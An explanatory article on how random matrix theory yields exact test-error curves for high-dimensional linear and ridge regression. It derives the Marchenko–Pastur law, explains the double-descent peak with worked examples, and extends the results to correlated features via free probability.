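# Random matrix theory and exact generalisation curves for high-dimensional linear models and linear networks

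## What is an exact generalisation curve, and why can one be computed for a linear model?

A generalisation curve shows how a trained model's error on new data changes with something the modeller controls, such as the number of training samples, the number of parameters or the length of training. Most such curves are measured by training the model many times, but for linear models they can also be calculated. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of features, and training changes only the weights. Its error depends on the training inputs through one large random matrix. Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of such matrices, gives the value that the error approaches as the matrix grows. The resulting curve is exact because it is a formula for the test error itself, with all its constants.

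Much of the interest in these formulas comes from double descent. As a model grows, its test error often rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the point at which it has just enough parameters to fit every training label, and then falls again. Many modern models are beyond this threshold and far larger than the older textbook account recommends. In that account, test error is U-shaped in model size because small models miss the pattern and large ones fit the noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, counts linear regression with no penalty on the weights among the cleanest solvable cases of double descent.

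### The regression problem

The training data consist of n samples. Each has p numerical features, collected in a vector xᵢ, and a label yᵢ. In document classification, for instance, a feature may count how often one dictionary word occurs, and p can then be much larger than n. The theory assumes that the labels follow a linear rule with noise:

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ

Here β is the vector of true weights, with squared length r², and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of the inputs and across samples. The features have mean zero and population covariance Σ, a p by p matrix. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along its direction. Each row of the n by p matrix X holds one sample's features, and the vector y holds the labels. The most important quantity will be the ratio γ = p/n, which is below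 1 when there are more samples than weights and above 1 when there are fewer.

The training error of a weight vector b is the average squared miss on the training labels, ‖y − Xb‖²/n. The test error is the expected squared miss on a new sample from the same source. Of that, σ² is noise that no predictor can avoid. What remains is the excess test error of the fitted weights β̂:

R = E[(x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ)²] = E[(β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β)]

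The average is over the new input x₀ and the training noise, with the training inputs X held fixed. R is still random because it depends on the draw of X.

Least squares means choosing b to minimise the training error. With fewer features than samples there is normally one minimiser. With more features than samples there are infinitely many, all fitting the labels perfectly, and something has to decide among them. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖b‖² to the training error, which makes the solution unique again:

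β̂_λ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n, where Σ̂ = XᵀX/n

The sample covariance Σ̂ estimates Σ from the training inputs. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution tends to β̂ = Σ̂⁺Xᵀy/n, the shortest weight vector among all the minimisers of the training error. The pseudo-inverse Σ̂⁺ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ and leaves the zero ones at zero. When p exceeds n, β̂ fits every label, so it is called the minimum-norm interpolator.

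Gradient descent, the repeated small downhill steps by which people train most models, reaches the shortest solution without an explicit constraint on length if it starts from zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. Each step adds t·Xᵀ(y − Xb) to the current weights b, where t is the step size. This is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never leave the space that those inputs span. If t is no larger than one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the steps converge to a minimiser of the training error. Any two minimisers differ by a vector perpendicular to every training input, so the span contains exactly one of them. Every other minimiser equals that one plus a nonzero perpendicular vector, so it is longer.

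### Which models are linear in their weights

A linear model is linear in its trained weights, but it can depend on the inputs in any way. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, point out that most solvable models of neural network training have the form f(x) = w·φ(x), with trained weights w and features φ(x) that stay fixed during training. Ordinary regression is the case φ(x) = x. Kernel methods use very many features, often infinitely many, and work with a similarity function between inputs instead of the features themselves. In a random-feature model, φ consists of network layers with frozen random weights, and only the last layer is trained.

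A full neural network can also come close to this form. Suppose its p parameters start at θ₀, its output there is near zero, and training moves the parameters only by a small amount β. A first-order expansion then gives

f(z; θ₀ + β) ≈ ∇f(z; θ₀)ᵀβ

This model is nonlinear in the input z but linear in β. Each feature is the derivative of the output with respect to one parameter at the start of training. Very wide networks behave this way under a suitable scaling of their weights, in what theorists call the lazy regime. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe a limitation of this regime, which is that the features hardly change during training, whereas networks in practice usually develop new ones. Hastie and colleagues give the same caveat about their own results and add that learning the features could considerably change how an interpolator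 behaves.

A linear network with several trained layers is not a linear model by this definition. Its output is linear in its input but not in its weights, because it multiplies the weights of different layers together.

### Bias and variance in a few lines

Put y = Xβ + ε into the ridge formula and subtract β:

β̂_λ − β = −λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β + (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀε/n

The term with β is the systematic error that the penalty causes. The term with ε is the training noise, passed through the fit. To get R, square the whole expression with Σ in the middle and average over the noise. The cross terms vanish because the noise has mean zero, the average of εεᵀ is σ²I, and XᵀX is nΣ̂. That leaves R = B + V, with

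B = λ² βᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β

V = (σ²/n) Tr[Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹]

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. B is the bias and V the variance. Letting λ go to zero gives the minimum-norm solution:

B = βᵀΠΣΠβ and V = (σ²/n) Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ), where Π = I − Σ̂⁺Σ̂

The matrix Π projects onto the directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. When p is below n, there are normally no such directions, so the bias is zero. When p is above n, the training inputs span only n of the p directions. The fitted weights are zero along the rest, so the fit misses any part of β that lies there.

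These formulas don't contain the labels. They depend on the noise only through its variance, and on the training inputs only through Σ̂, mostly through the resolvent (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹. A peak in the curve could come from the variance term. If Σ is the identity, Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ) is the sum of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues s of the sample covariance. A direction in which the training inputs vary little has a small s, and the fit divides the noise by s, so one eigenvalue of 0.01 adds as much to the sum as a hundred eigenvalues of 1.

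### Why the error stops fluctuating, and what the classical limit misses

In classical statistics, p stays fixed while n grows. Every entry of Σ̂ then converges to the matching entry of Σ, Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) tends to p, and the variance is about σ²p/n. Each feature adds about σ²/n to the variance, and more data always reduce it.

In the proportional limit, where n and p grow together at a fixed ratio γ = p/n, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance Σ̂ do not converge to those of Σ. Each entry of Σ̂ has an error of only about 1/√n, but these errors add up over p² entries. For independent Gaussian features of variance one, the squared errors sum to (p² + p)/n on average. This sum equals the total squared distance of the p eigenvalues from their true value, 1, so the average squared distance per eigenvalue is (p + 1)/n, or roughly γ. With two samples per feature, a typical eigenvalue is off by about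 0.7, whether there are a thousand features or a million.

The overall spread of the eigenvalues does become predictable, approaching a fixed shape called the Marchenko–Pastur law. Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, explain the difference using a vector of m independent entries with mean zero and variance one. When m is large, the vector is far from its mean, at a squared distance of about m, but the average of its entries is within about 1/√m of zero. Similarly, a large random matrix does not converge, but single numbers computed from it do.

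The average (1/p)Tr(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ fluctuates little because no single sample can change it much. Σ̂ is a sum of n terms, one per sample, and replacing one sample shifts the trace by at most 1/λ, however extreme the new sample is. Marchenko and Pastur (1967) used a bound of this kind in *Distribution of Eigenvalues for Some Sets of Random Matrices*. After division by p, each sample can move the average by at most 1/(pλ). Since the n samples are independent, their combined effect has a standard deviation of at most about √n/(pλ), which at fixed γ shrinks like 1/√n. Quadratic forms such as the bias need a more careful argument because a sample might line up with β, but a vector of many independent features lines up only weakly with any fixed direction. Once the fluctuations vanish, the error equals its average, which can be calculated.

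The argument weakens as λ goes to zero. For the minimum-norm solution, it requires the smallest nonzero eigenvalues to stay away from zero, and at γ = 1 they do not. Hastie and colleagues therefore keep p/n at least a fixed distance from 1 in their theorems.

For γ below 1, the excess test error of least squares tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ), while the classical answer is σ²γ. The difference is negligible at ten samples per feature, where the error is 0.11σ² instead of 0.10σ². At two samples per feature it is σ² instead of 0.5σ², and at p = 0.9n it is 9σ² instead of 0.9σ². The spread of the eigenvalues causes the gap, because the small ones add more to the sum of 1/s than the large ones take away. The limit is the same for every well-behaved Σ, because if x = Σ^½z, where z has independent entries of variance one, then Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) is the trace of the inverse sample covariance of z.

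Liao and Mahoney plot test error against the number of training samples n for p = 512 Gaussian features, with σ² = 0.1 and a penalty of 10⁻⁵. As n approaches 512 from below, adding training data increases the test error. The error peaks at n = p and then falls. A penalty of 0.1 flattens most of the peak. A theory that keeps p fixed as n grows does not predict this peak, because it only describes the case where n is much larger than p.

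Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, showed why the proportional limit is the interesting case for isotropic Gaussian inputs (Σ = I). If p/n goes to zero, the standard theory is adequate. If p/n goes to infinity, no estimator can improve on guessing that all weights are zero, in the worst case over β of a given length. Dicker also bounded the error from using the limit at finite size, for ridge regression with the best penalty. The bound is of order n^(−1/2) when p/n stays away from 1, but only n^(−1/8) for ranges that include 1.

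### Exact curves and upper bounds

Most of learning theory uses upper bounds, which guarantee with high probability that the test error is below some expression, often for every data distribution in a wide class. An exact curve gives the error itself, but it applies to far fewer distributions because it needs a specific assumption about the data. Exact curves are useful for studying how the error changes, since an upper bound can rise and fall when the error does not. Comparing two upper bounds also cannot establish which of two methods is better. Huang and Deng judge that worst-case guarantees often fail to explain how heavily overparameterised networks behave.

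Rates of convergence are not much help in the proportional limit because the excess error generally does not go to zero (*Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, 2025). The quantity of interest is therefore the constant that the excess error approaches.

In regression with a norm constraint, a bound can depend on the wrong quantity. One line of theory ties the error to B, the maximum length allowed for the weight vector. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) points out that for any fixed p and B the excess error eventually behaves like σ²p/n, which does not involve B. The norm matters at an earlier stage, when noise is low relative to the error still to be removed and the excess error falls like B²/n. There are other regimes between and around these stages, and a single bound does not show where one ends and the next begins.

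Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, found a clearer example in regularised discriminant analysis, a classification method closely related to ridge regression. They compared two covariance matrices Σ with similar condition numbers (the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue), and set the classes so that the best possible classifier had a 1% error rate in both cases. One problem was still far harder than the other. Many published bounds depend on Σ only through its largest eigenvalue, and Dobriban and Wager conclude that these bounds are probably not sharp, because the whole spectrum matters.

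### How the formulas came about

The mathematics is much older than the application. Marchenko and Pastur followed work by Dyson and Lifshitz on the energy levels of disordered physical systems. They studied a fixed matrix plus a sum of many random rank-one matrices. A sample covariance matrix has this form, with the fixed matrix equal to zero. They proved that the eigenvalue distribution converges to a nonrandom one when the number of terms grows in proportion to the dimension.

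Physicists brought the idea to learning machines around 1990. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), Vallet and co-workers saw the peak in test error in experiments on artificial data in 1989, Opper and co-workers derived it in particular settings in 1990, and Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000. In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, a 1990 conference paper that preceded their longer 1992 article, Krogh and Hertz wrote the test error as an integral over the eigenvalue density of the input correlations. Without noise, the final error of a model trained from zero was r²(1 − n/p) when n is below p, and zero when n is above p. They took the eigenvalue density from earlier physics work by Hertz and did not cite Marchenko and Pastur.

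Statisticians reached the same kind of result by a different method. Dicker derived a closed formula for the error of optimally tuned ridge regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs and proved that, in the limit, no other estimator has a lower worst-case error over β of a given length. Dobriban and Wager (2018) allowed any covariance Σ, but assumed that each feature has a small, independent random effect on the label. Their limiting error depends on the data only through the traces of the resolvent and of its square.

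Starting in 2019, soon after double descent in neural networks became a prominent puzzle, Hastie and colleagues applied these tools to the minimum-norm interpolator. They studied models that leave out some of the relevant features, inputs with hidden low-dimensional structure, and features from a random nonlinear layer, and they found cases in which the lowest test error lies beyond the interpolation threshold. They regarded the isotropic case as a straightforward application of standard random matrix results. Handling a general Σ together with a general β took new work, some of it by other groups building on their first version. Atanasov and colleagues later reduced many of these derivations to a few lines of algebra.

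## How does the Marchenko–Pastur law give the test error for isotropic data?

When Σ is the identity, the test error of least squares has a variance term, set by the sum of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues s of the sample covariance, and a bias term, equal to the squared length of the component of β orthogonal to the training inputs. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the sum, and a symmetry argument gives the bias.

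### The law

Take features that are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and let n and p grow with p/n tending to γ. The share of sample eigenvalues near a value s then approaches a fixed density:

f(s) = √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πγs), for s between s₋ = (1 − √γ)² and s₊ = (1 + √γ)²

The density is zero outside this interval. When γ exceeds 1, the law also has a point mass of 1 − 1/γ at s = 0, because a sample covariance made from n samples has rank at most n, and so at least p − n of its p eigenvalues are zero.

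The eigenvalues run from 0.47 to 1.73 with ten samples per feature, from 0.09 to 2.91 with two, and from 0 to 4 with one. With two features per sample (γ = 2), half of the eigenvalues are zero and the other half lie between 0.17 and 5.83. The gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue therefore closes only at γ = 1.

### Deriving the law by removing one sample

The derivation works with the Stieltjes transform, which at the point −λ is the average of 1/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues:

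m(−λ) = lim (1/p) Tr(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹

We write m for m(−λ). Yaskov (2015), in *A short proof of the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, derives an equation for m by adding one sample to the n existing ones. Removing a sample instead gives the same equation.

Write Q for the resolvent (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹. Multiplying Q by its own inverse gives the identity, whose trace is p. Since Σ̂ is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ/n over the samples, this means

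p = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢᵀQxᵢ + λ Tr Q

The terms xᵢᵀQxᵢ are hard to evaluate directly because Q itself contains xᵢ. Let Qᵢ be the resolvent without sample i, still dividing by n. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a change of rank one, then gives

xᵢᵀQxᵢ/n = tᵢ/(1 + tᵢ), where tᵢ = xᵢᵀQᵢxᵢ/n

Now xᵢ and Qᵢ are independent. The product xᵢᵀQᵢxᵢ is a double sum over pairs of features. Pairs of different features average to zero and each squared feature averages to one, so the whole sum averages to Tr Qᵢ. Its fluctuations are small compared with p. Removing one sample moves the trace by at most 1/λ, so Tr Qᵢ is close to Tr Q, which is close to pm. Every tᵢ is therefore close to γm, and the trace identity becomes

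p = n·γm/(1 + γm) + λpm

Dividing by p and clearing the fraction leaves a quadratic equation:

γλm² + (1 − γ + λ)m − 1 = 0

Its positive root is

m(−λ) = [−(1 − γ + λ) + √((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ)] / (2γλ)

The only property of the data this argument uses is that xᵢᵀQᵢxᵢ stays close to its average, which holds for Gaussian features and many others. The factor 1 + γm also appears in the formulas for correlated features, where λ(1 + γm) is the effective ridge κ.

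The density follows from the same quadratic, which still holds when −λ is replaced by a complex number z. The density at s is the limit of the imaginary part of m(z) divided by π, as z approaches s from above the real line. At z = s, the expression under the square root in the solution for m is (1 − γ − s)² − 4γs = (s − s₋)(s − s₊). The solution has an imaginary part only where this expression is negative, which is between the two edges. There, f(s) is the square root of the expression's absolute value, divided by 2πγs.

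### From the law to the error curve

Below the threshold the fit has no bias, and the variance is (σ²/n) Tr Σ̂⁻¹. At λ = 0 the quadratic reduces to (1 − γ)m = 1, so the average of 1/s over the eigenvalues is 1/(1 − γ). The trace is p times this average, and p/n = γ, so the variance is σ²γ/(1 − γ).

Above the threshold, m grows without limit as λ goes to zero, because the zero eigenvalues of Σ̂ contribute (1 − 1/γ)/λ. Subtracting this part from the root leaves 1/(γ(γ − 1)) in the limit, which is the contribution of the nonzero eigenvalues. Multiplying by σ²γ gives a variance of σ²/(γ − 1). *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator* (2023) gets the same variance from the n by n matrix XXᵀ/n, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Σ̂ and no zero eigenvalues when p exceeds n. The average a of 1/s over the eigenvalues s of XXᵀ/n solves 1 − 1/γ = 1/(1 + a),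 so a = 1/(γ − 1).

The bias is ‖Πβ‖², where Π projects onto the directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. If the features are independent Gaussians, applying the same rotation to every input leaves their distribution unchanged, so the average of ‖Πβ‖² depends on β only through its length r. This average is therefore the same for a β of length r along any coordinate axis, and averaging over all p axes gives r² Tr(Π)/p. The trace of a projection is the dimension of the space it projects onto, here p − n, so the average bias is r²(1 − n/p), which tends to r²(1 − 1/γ).

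The bias of a single draw is also close to this average. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, observe that the relative position of a fixed β and a random subspace has the same distribution as that of a random β and a fixed subspace. The bias therefore depends on how much of a random vector's squared length falls on n of its p coordinates. For n = 500 and p = 1000, this is half, give or take 0.02. Hastie and colleagues prove that the limit also holds for non-Gaussian features if they are independent and satisfy a mild moment condition.

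Together these pieces give the curve:

R = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

R = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

Below the threshold, the model fits the noise in the p directions of sample space that the feature columns span, and the noise in the remaining n − p directions stays in the residual. The training error is therefore σ²(n − p)/n, or σ²(1 − γ). At and beyond the threshold it is zero. Lolas (2020), in *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory*, obtains this limit for every Σ, so the training error does not depend on how the features correlate. It is also a poor guide to the test error. Below the threshold, the total test error, including the noise σ², is σ²/(1 − γ), which is 1/(1 − γ)² times the training error. That ratio is 4 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.9.

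### A worked example

Let r² = 5 and σ² = 1. Predicting zero for every input has an excess error of r² = 5, so a model is worth fitting only if its excess error is below 5. The last column is for ridge regression with the best penalty.

| γ = p/n | Training error | Bias | Variance | Excess test error | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
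| 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 1.79 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Least squares does worse than predicting zero when γ is between SNR/(SNR + 1) and SNR/(SNR − 1), where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is r²/σ². Here those limits are 0.83 and 1.25. Past the threshold, variance falls and bias rises as γ increases, and the error reaches a local minimum of 2rσ − σ², or 3.47 here, at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1), or 1.81. The error then climbs back towards 5, because n samples give information about a shrinking fraction of the p equally important weights.

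If the noise is at least as strong as the signal (SNR of 1 or less), the error has no local minimum. It falls from the peak towards r² but stays above it, so an interpolator with any number of features is worse than no model.

The limit is accurate at moderate sizes. Belkin and colleagues derive the average error for Gaussian features at every finite n and p. Their formula replaces σ²γ/(1 − γ) with σ²p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and σ²/(γ − 1) with σ²n/(p − n − 1) above it. With 100 samples, the example's average errors are 1.02 at p = 50, 10 at p = 90 and 3.51 at p = 200, against limits of 1, 9 and 3.5. The average is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1 because some training sets give extremely large errors, although the error for any single training set is finite.

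### Why the error peaks and then falls

The peak comes entirely from the variance, which small positive eigenvalues increase. At γ = 1, the eigenvalue density near zero behaves like 1/(π√s), so about 6% of the eigenvalues are below 0.01 and the average of 1/s is infinite. At γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, no eigenvalues lie just above zero.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, explain the peak this way. The exactly zero eigenvalues above the threshold do not contribute to the peak, because the weights stay at zero in those directions and so pick up no noise. Their simulations with 300 features, 20 trials per setting and an SNR of 5 match the predicted training and test errors at γ = 0.5, 1 and 2. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, similarly uses the smallest singular value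 of X to locate the peak.

The variance also has a geometric interpretation. Above the threshold it is σ² Tr(XXᵀ)⁻¹, and the i-th diagonal entry of that inverse is one over the squared distance from input xᵢ to the space spanned by the other n − 1 inputs. To fit the noise in one label without changing the other fitted labels, the weights have to move along the part of xᵢ that is perpendicular to all the other inputs. The shorter that part is, the further they have to move. For Gaussian features the squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians, and the average of its reciprocal is 1/(p − n − 1). With 100 samples, reducing the number of features from 200 to 102 reduces the number of terms in the sum from 101 to 3 and raises the average reciprocal from 1/99 to 1.

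The second descent occurs because the fitted weight vector gets shorter as features are added beyond p = n. At p = n, normally only one weight vector fits the labels. With more features, many do, and the minimum-norm solution is the shortest of them, which spreads the fit over more weights and makes each one smaller. Hastie and colleagues give the limit of the average squared length of the fitted weights as r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it. In the example, it is 14 at γ = 0.9, 14.5 at γ = 1.1 and 0.6 at γ = 10.

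These results are consistent with the bias–variance decomposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that the textbook U-shaped curve depends on the further assumption that variance always grows with model size, which fails near the interpolation threshold.

### Adding a ridge penalty

With λ above zero and Σ = I, the bias formula becomes λ² times a quadratic form in (Σ̂ + λI)⁻². Its limit is r²λ²m′(−λ), where m′(−λ) is the average of 1/(s + λ)². The variance is σ²γ times the average of s/(s + λ)², and s/(s + λ)² equals 1/(s + λ) − λ/(s + λ)². Hence

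R = r²λ²m′(−λ) + σ²γ[m(−λ) − λm′(−λ)]

The best λ can be found one eigenvalue at a time. A direction with sample eigenvalue s adds to the error an amount proportional to

(r²λ² + σ²γs)/(s + λ)²

The derivative of this with respect to λ has the same sign as r²λ − σ²γ, whatever the value of s > 0. So a single penalty, λ = σ²γ/r², is best for all the directions at once. At this value the terms with m′ cancel, and the error is

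R = σ²γ m(−λ)

At γ = 1 the formula simplifies to (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4r²σ²))/2. In the example this is 1.79, whereas the interpolator's error is infinite. With the ridge penalty, a direction with eigenvalue s contributes in proportion to σ²γ/(s + λ) instead of σ²γ/s. For s = 0 this equals r², the error from ignoring that direction. The table's last column rises steadily with γ towards 5, without a peak. The penalty makes the largest difference near the threshold, and at γ = 10 ridge improves on interpolation by only 0.02.

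Lolas gives a Bayesian reason for the penalty σ²γ/r². If the weights are independent Gaussians with variance r²/p and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the average of the weights given the data, which is the best possible estimate, is the ridge estimate with this penalty. Lolas also shows that no other way of shrinking the singular values of X gives a lower limiting error, even when the weights are not Gaussian.

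In practice r² and σ² are unknown. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model n times, each time without one sample, and measures the error on the sample left out. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing λ by this method gives the same limiting error as the best λ, for isotropic features and a randomly drawn β.

The shortcut formula for cross-validation also ties the training error to the test error. The number xᵢᵀQxᵢ/n is the leverage of sample i, the amount by which the prediction at xᵢ changes when the label yᵢ changes by one. A sample's residual in the full fit equals its residual when left out, multiplied by one minus its leverage. In the limit all the leverages equal γm/(1 + γm), so one minus the leverage is 1/(1 + γm), and

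total test error = (1 + γm)² × training error

At γ = 1 with the best penalty, the example has a total test error of 2.79 and a training error of 0.36. The model has enough parameters to fit every label, but the penalty prevents it.

### What the isotropic curve misses

Neural networks show a similar curve. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent side by side in a linear model and in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. In the isotropic model, the error is lowest as γ goes to zero, well below the threshold, and very large models end up no better than predicting zero. However, Belkin and colleagues note that in the earlier experiments that gave double descent its name, the largest models had the lowest error in many, but not all, cases. Advani and Saxe trained nonlinear networks on labels from another network and found that the best error during training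 kept falling as the trained network grew, even when it had many more hidden units than samples.

Part of the mismatch arises because raising γ by adding features also changes the target. Every feature in the model affects the label and the total signal r² is fixed, so adding features spreads the same signal over more weights. The curve better describes one fixed problem in which n varies. A study of model size should keep the target fixed while adding more of the target's features to the model.

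Hastie and colleagues set up this case by letting the label depend on features that the model does not contain. Let φ be the share of r² that the included features carry. If all the features are independent, the omitted ones look to the model exactly like extra label noise of variance r²(1 − φ). The curve is the earlier one with r² replaced by r²φ and σ² replaced by σ² + r²(1 − φ), plus r²(1 − φ) for the part of the target that the model cannot represent:

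R = r²(1 − φ) + [σ² + r²(1 − φ)]·γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

R = r²(1 − φ) + r²φ(1 − 1/γ) + [σ² + r²(1 − φ)]/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

Adding a feature now has some benefit, because it raises φ and turns noise into signal. The location of the minimum depends on how quickly φ rises. Hastie and colleagues use 1 − φ = (1 + γ)⁻ᵃ, where a larger a means that the first features capture more of the signal. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1 as before, a = 5 gives a lowest error of about 2.2, near γ = 0.4, while the best interpolator has an error of about 3.5. With a = 2, the best model below the threshold has an error of 4.59 and the best interpolator, at γ of about 2.8, has 4.09, so the global minimum is now past the threshold. Even then, the error eventually rises again towards 5.

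Belkin and colleagues work out a similar case at finite size. The label depends on 100 independent Gaussian features with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, there are 40 samples, and the model includes p of the features, chosen at random. The excess error is 1 with no features, 1.68 with 20, and infinite around p = 40, then falls to its minimum of 0.63 with all 100. There is no first descent, because every feature added below p = 40 increases the error. They show that the full model has the lowest error whenever r²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1), where D is the total number of features and n is the number of samples.

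The order of the features matters as much as their number. If the squared weights fall off like 1/j² and the model takes the features in order of importance, the same formulas give the lowest error at 14 features, where the excess error is about 0.08, compared with 0.63 for the full model. A modeller who knows which features matter should stay well below the threshold. But Belkin and colleagues argue that machine learning usually involves many weak features and no reliable way to rank them.

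The advantage of interpolation in these examples also depends on leaving out the penalty. The same substitutions give the error of tuned ridge, which for a = 2 is lowest close to γ = 1, at about 3.24, compared with 4.09 for the interpolator at its best. Hastie and colleagues find that this minimum moves closer to γ = 1 as the SNR grows. With isotropic features, going far past the threshold only partly makes up for a missing penalty. Tuned ridge does best with roughly as many features as samples, which is the worst choice without a penalty.

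## How does free probability extend the formula to correlated features?

The isotropic derivation used only one property of the data, that xᵢᵀQᵢxᵢ is close to Tr Qᵢ when the matrix Qᵢ is independent of the sample xᵢ. With correlated features, xᵢᵀQᵢxᵢ is close to Tr(ΣQᵢ). This trace depends on how the eigenvectors of Σ align with those of the sample covariance, so the eigenvalues of the sample covariance are no longer enough.

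It helps to split the data into a fixed part and a random part. Write each sample as x = Σ^½z, where z has independent entries with mean zero and variance one, and collect the vectors z in the rows of Z. Then

Σ̂ = Σ^½ W Σ^½, where W = ZᵀZ/n

W is an isotropic sample covariance, so its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Atanasov and colleagues treat W as multiplicative noise on the true covariance Σ. With unlimited data, W is the identity and Σ̂ equals Σ. The spectrum of Σ is given and that of W is known, but the eigenvalues of a product usually also depend on how the eigenvectors of its factors are oriented relative to each other. Free probability covers the case in which this relative orientation is random.

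### Freeness

Dan Voiculescu developed free probability as pure mathematics. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), its aim is to extend statistical independence to random quantities whose order of multiplication matters.

Let ⟨A⟩ stand for Tr(A)/p, the average eigenvalue of A. The centred version of A is A − ⟨A⟩I, where I is the identity. Two large matrices A and B are free if ⟨·⟩ tends to zero for every product that alternates between centred polynomials in A and centred polynomials in B. Freeness first differs from ordinary independence in the product ABAB. If A and B are centred and free, ⟨ABAB⟩ tends to zero, whereas for two independent random numbers a and b with mean zero, the average of abab is the average of a² times the average of b², which is positive.

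If A and B are free but not centred, expanding them around their averages gives

⟨ABAB⟩ = ⟨A²⟩⟨B⟩² + ⟨A⟩²⟨B²⟩ − ⟨A⟩²⟨B⟩²

Suppose P and Q project onto two independent random subspaces, each with p/2 dimensions. Half the eigenvalues of each matrix are one and half are zero, and the formula gives ⟨PQPQ⟩ = 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/16 = 3/16. If P and Q are instead diagonal matrices with independent coin flips, 0 or 1, on the diagonal, their spectra are the same, but a quarter of the diagonal entries of PQPQ are one, so ⟨PQPQ⟩ = 1/4.

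A Gaussian W is free of any fixed Σ because its eigenvectors point in uniformly random directions relative to those of Σ. This follows from the rotation symmetry that gave the isotropic bias.

### The R-transform for sums

For a matrix A with eigenvalues s and a penalty λ, let m be the average of 1/(s + λ). If all the eigenvalues were equal to one number c, m would be 1/(c + λ). For any A, the common eigenvalue that would give the same m is therefore

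c = 1/m − λ

This c changes as λ changes, so it is a function of m. That function is the R-transform, R_A(m). (Textbooks write its argument as −m.) If A and B are free, their R-transforms add:

R_{A+B}(m) = R_A(m) + R_B(m)

*Notes on Free Probability Theory* presents the R-transform as the free analogue of the logarithm of the Fourier transform, which adds when one adds independent random numbers. Atanasov and colleagues prove that the R-transform also adds by expanding the resolvent of A + B in powers of B and averaging over random rotations of B. At large p, only some terms survive, and they sum to a constant shift of A.

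The trace identity from the isotropic derivation gives the R-transform of W at once. Dividing p = n·γm/(1 + γm) + λpm by pm leaves 1/m = 1/(1 + γm) + λ, so

R_W(m) = 1/(1 + γm)

For example, split the n samples into two batches of n/2, with isotropic sample covariances W₁ and W₂, so that W = ½W₁ + ½W₂. Each batch has twice as many features per sample as the full data, so W₁ and W₂ each have R-transform 1/(1 + 2γm). Halving a matrix halves both the R-transform and its argument, so ½W₁ and ½W₂ each have R-transform ½/(1 + γm). These add up to 1/(1 + γm), the R-transform of W. *Methods of free probability* (2022) calls this the semigroup property of the Marchenko–Pastur laws.

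### The S-transform for products

Products need the same number c as a function of a different average. Let d be the average of s/(s + λ), the degrees of freedom of A at penalty λ. If every eigenvalue were c, d would be c/(c + λ), so

c = λd/(1 − d)

The S-transform is S_A(d) = 1/c, with c as a function of d. (Here too textbooks use −d.) If A and B are free, the S-transforms multiply:

S_{AB}(d) = S_A(d)·S_B(d)

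The rule holds for the symmetric product A^½BA^½, which has the same eigenvalues as AB.

The projections P and Q again make a small example. For P, d = ½/(1 + λ), which gives c = (1 − 2d)/(2 − 2d). The product PQP has the square of this as its common eigenvalue. Setting the square equal to λd/(1 − d) and solving for d yields

d = ½[1 − √(λ/(1 + λ))]

A matrix has these degrees of freedom if half of its eigenvalues are zero and the other half are cos²θ, with θ spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. The eigenvalues of PQP are the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, so two random half-dimensional subspaces meet at evenly spread angles. The average of cos⁴θ is 3/8, and half of that is the 3/16 found above.

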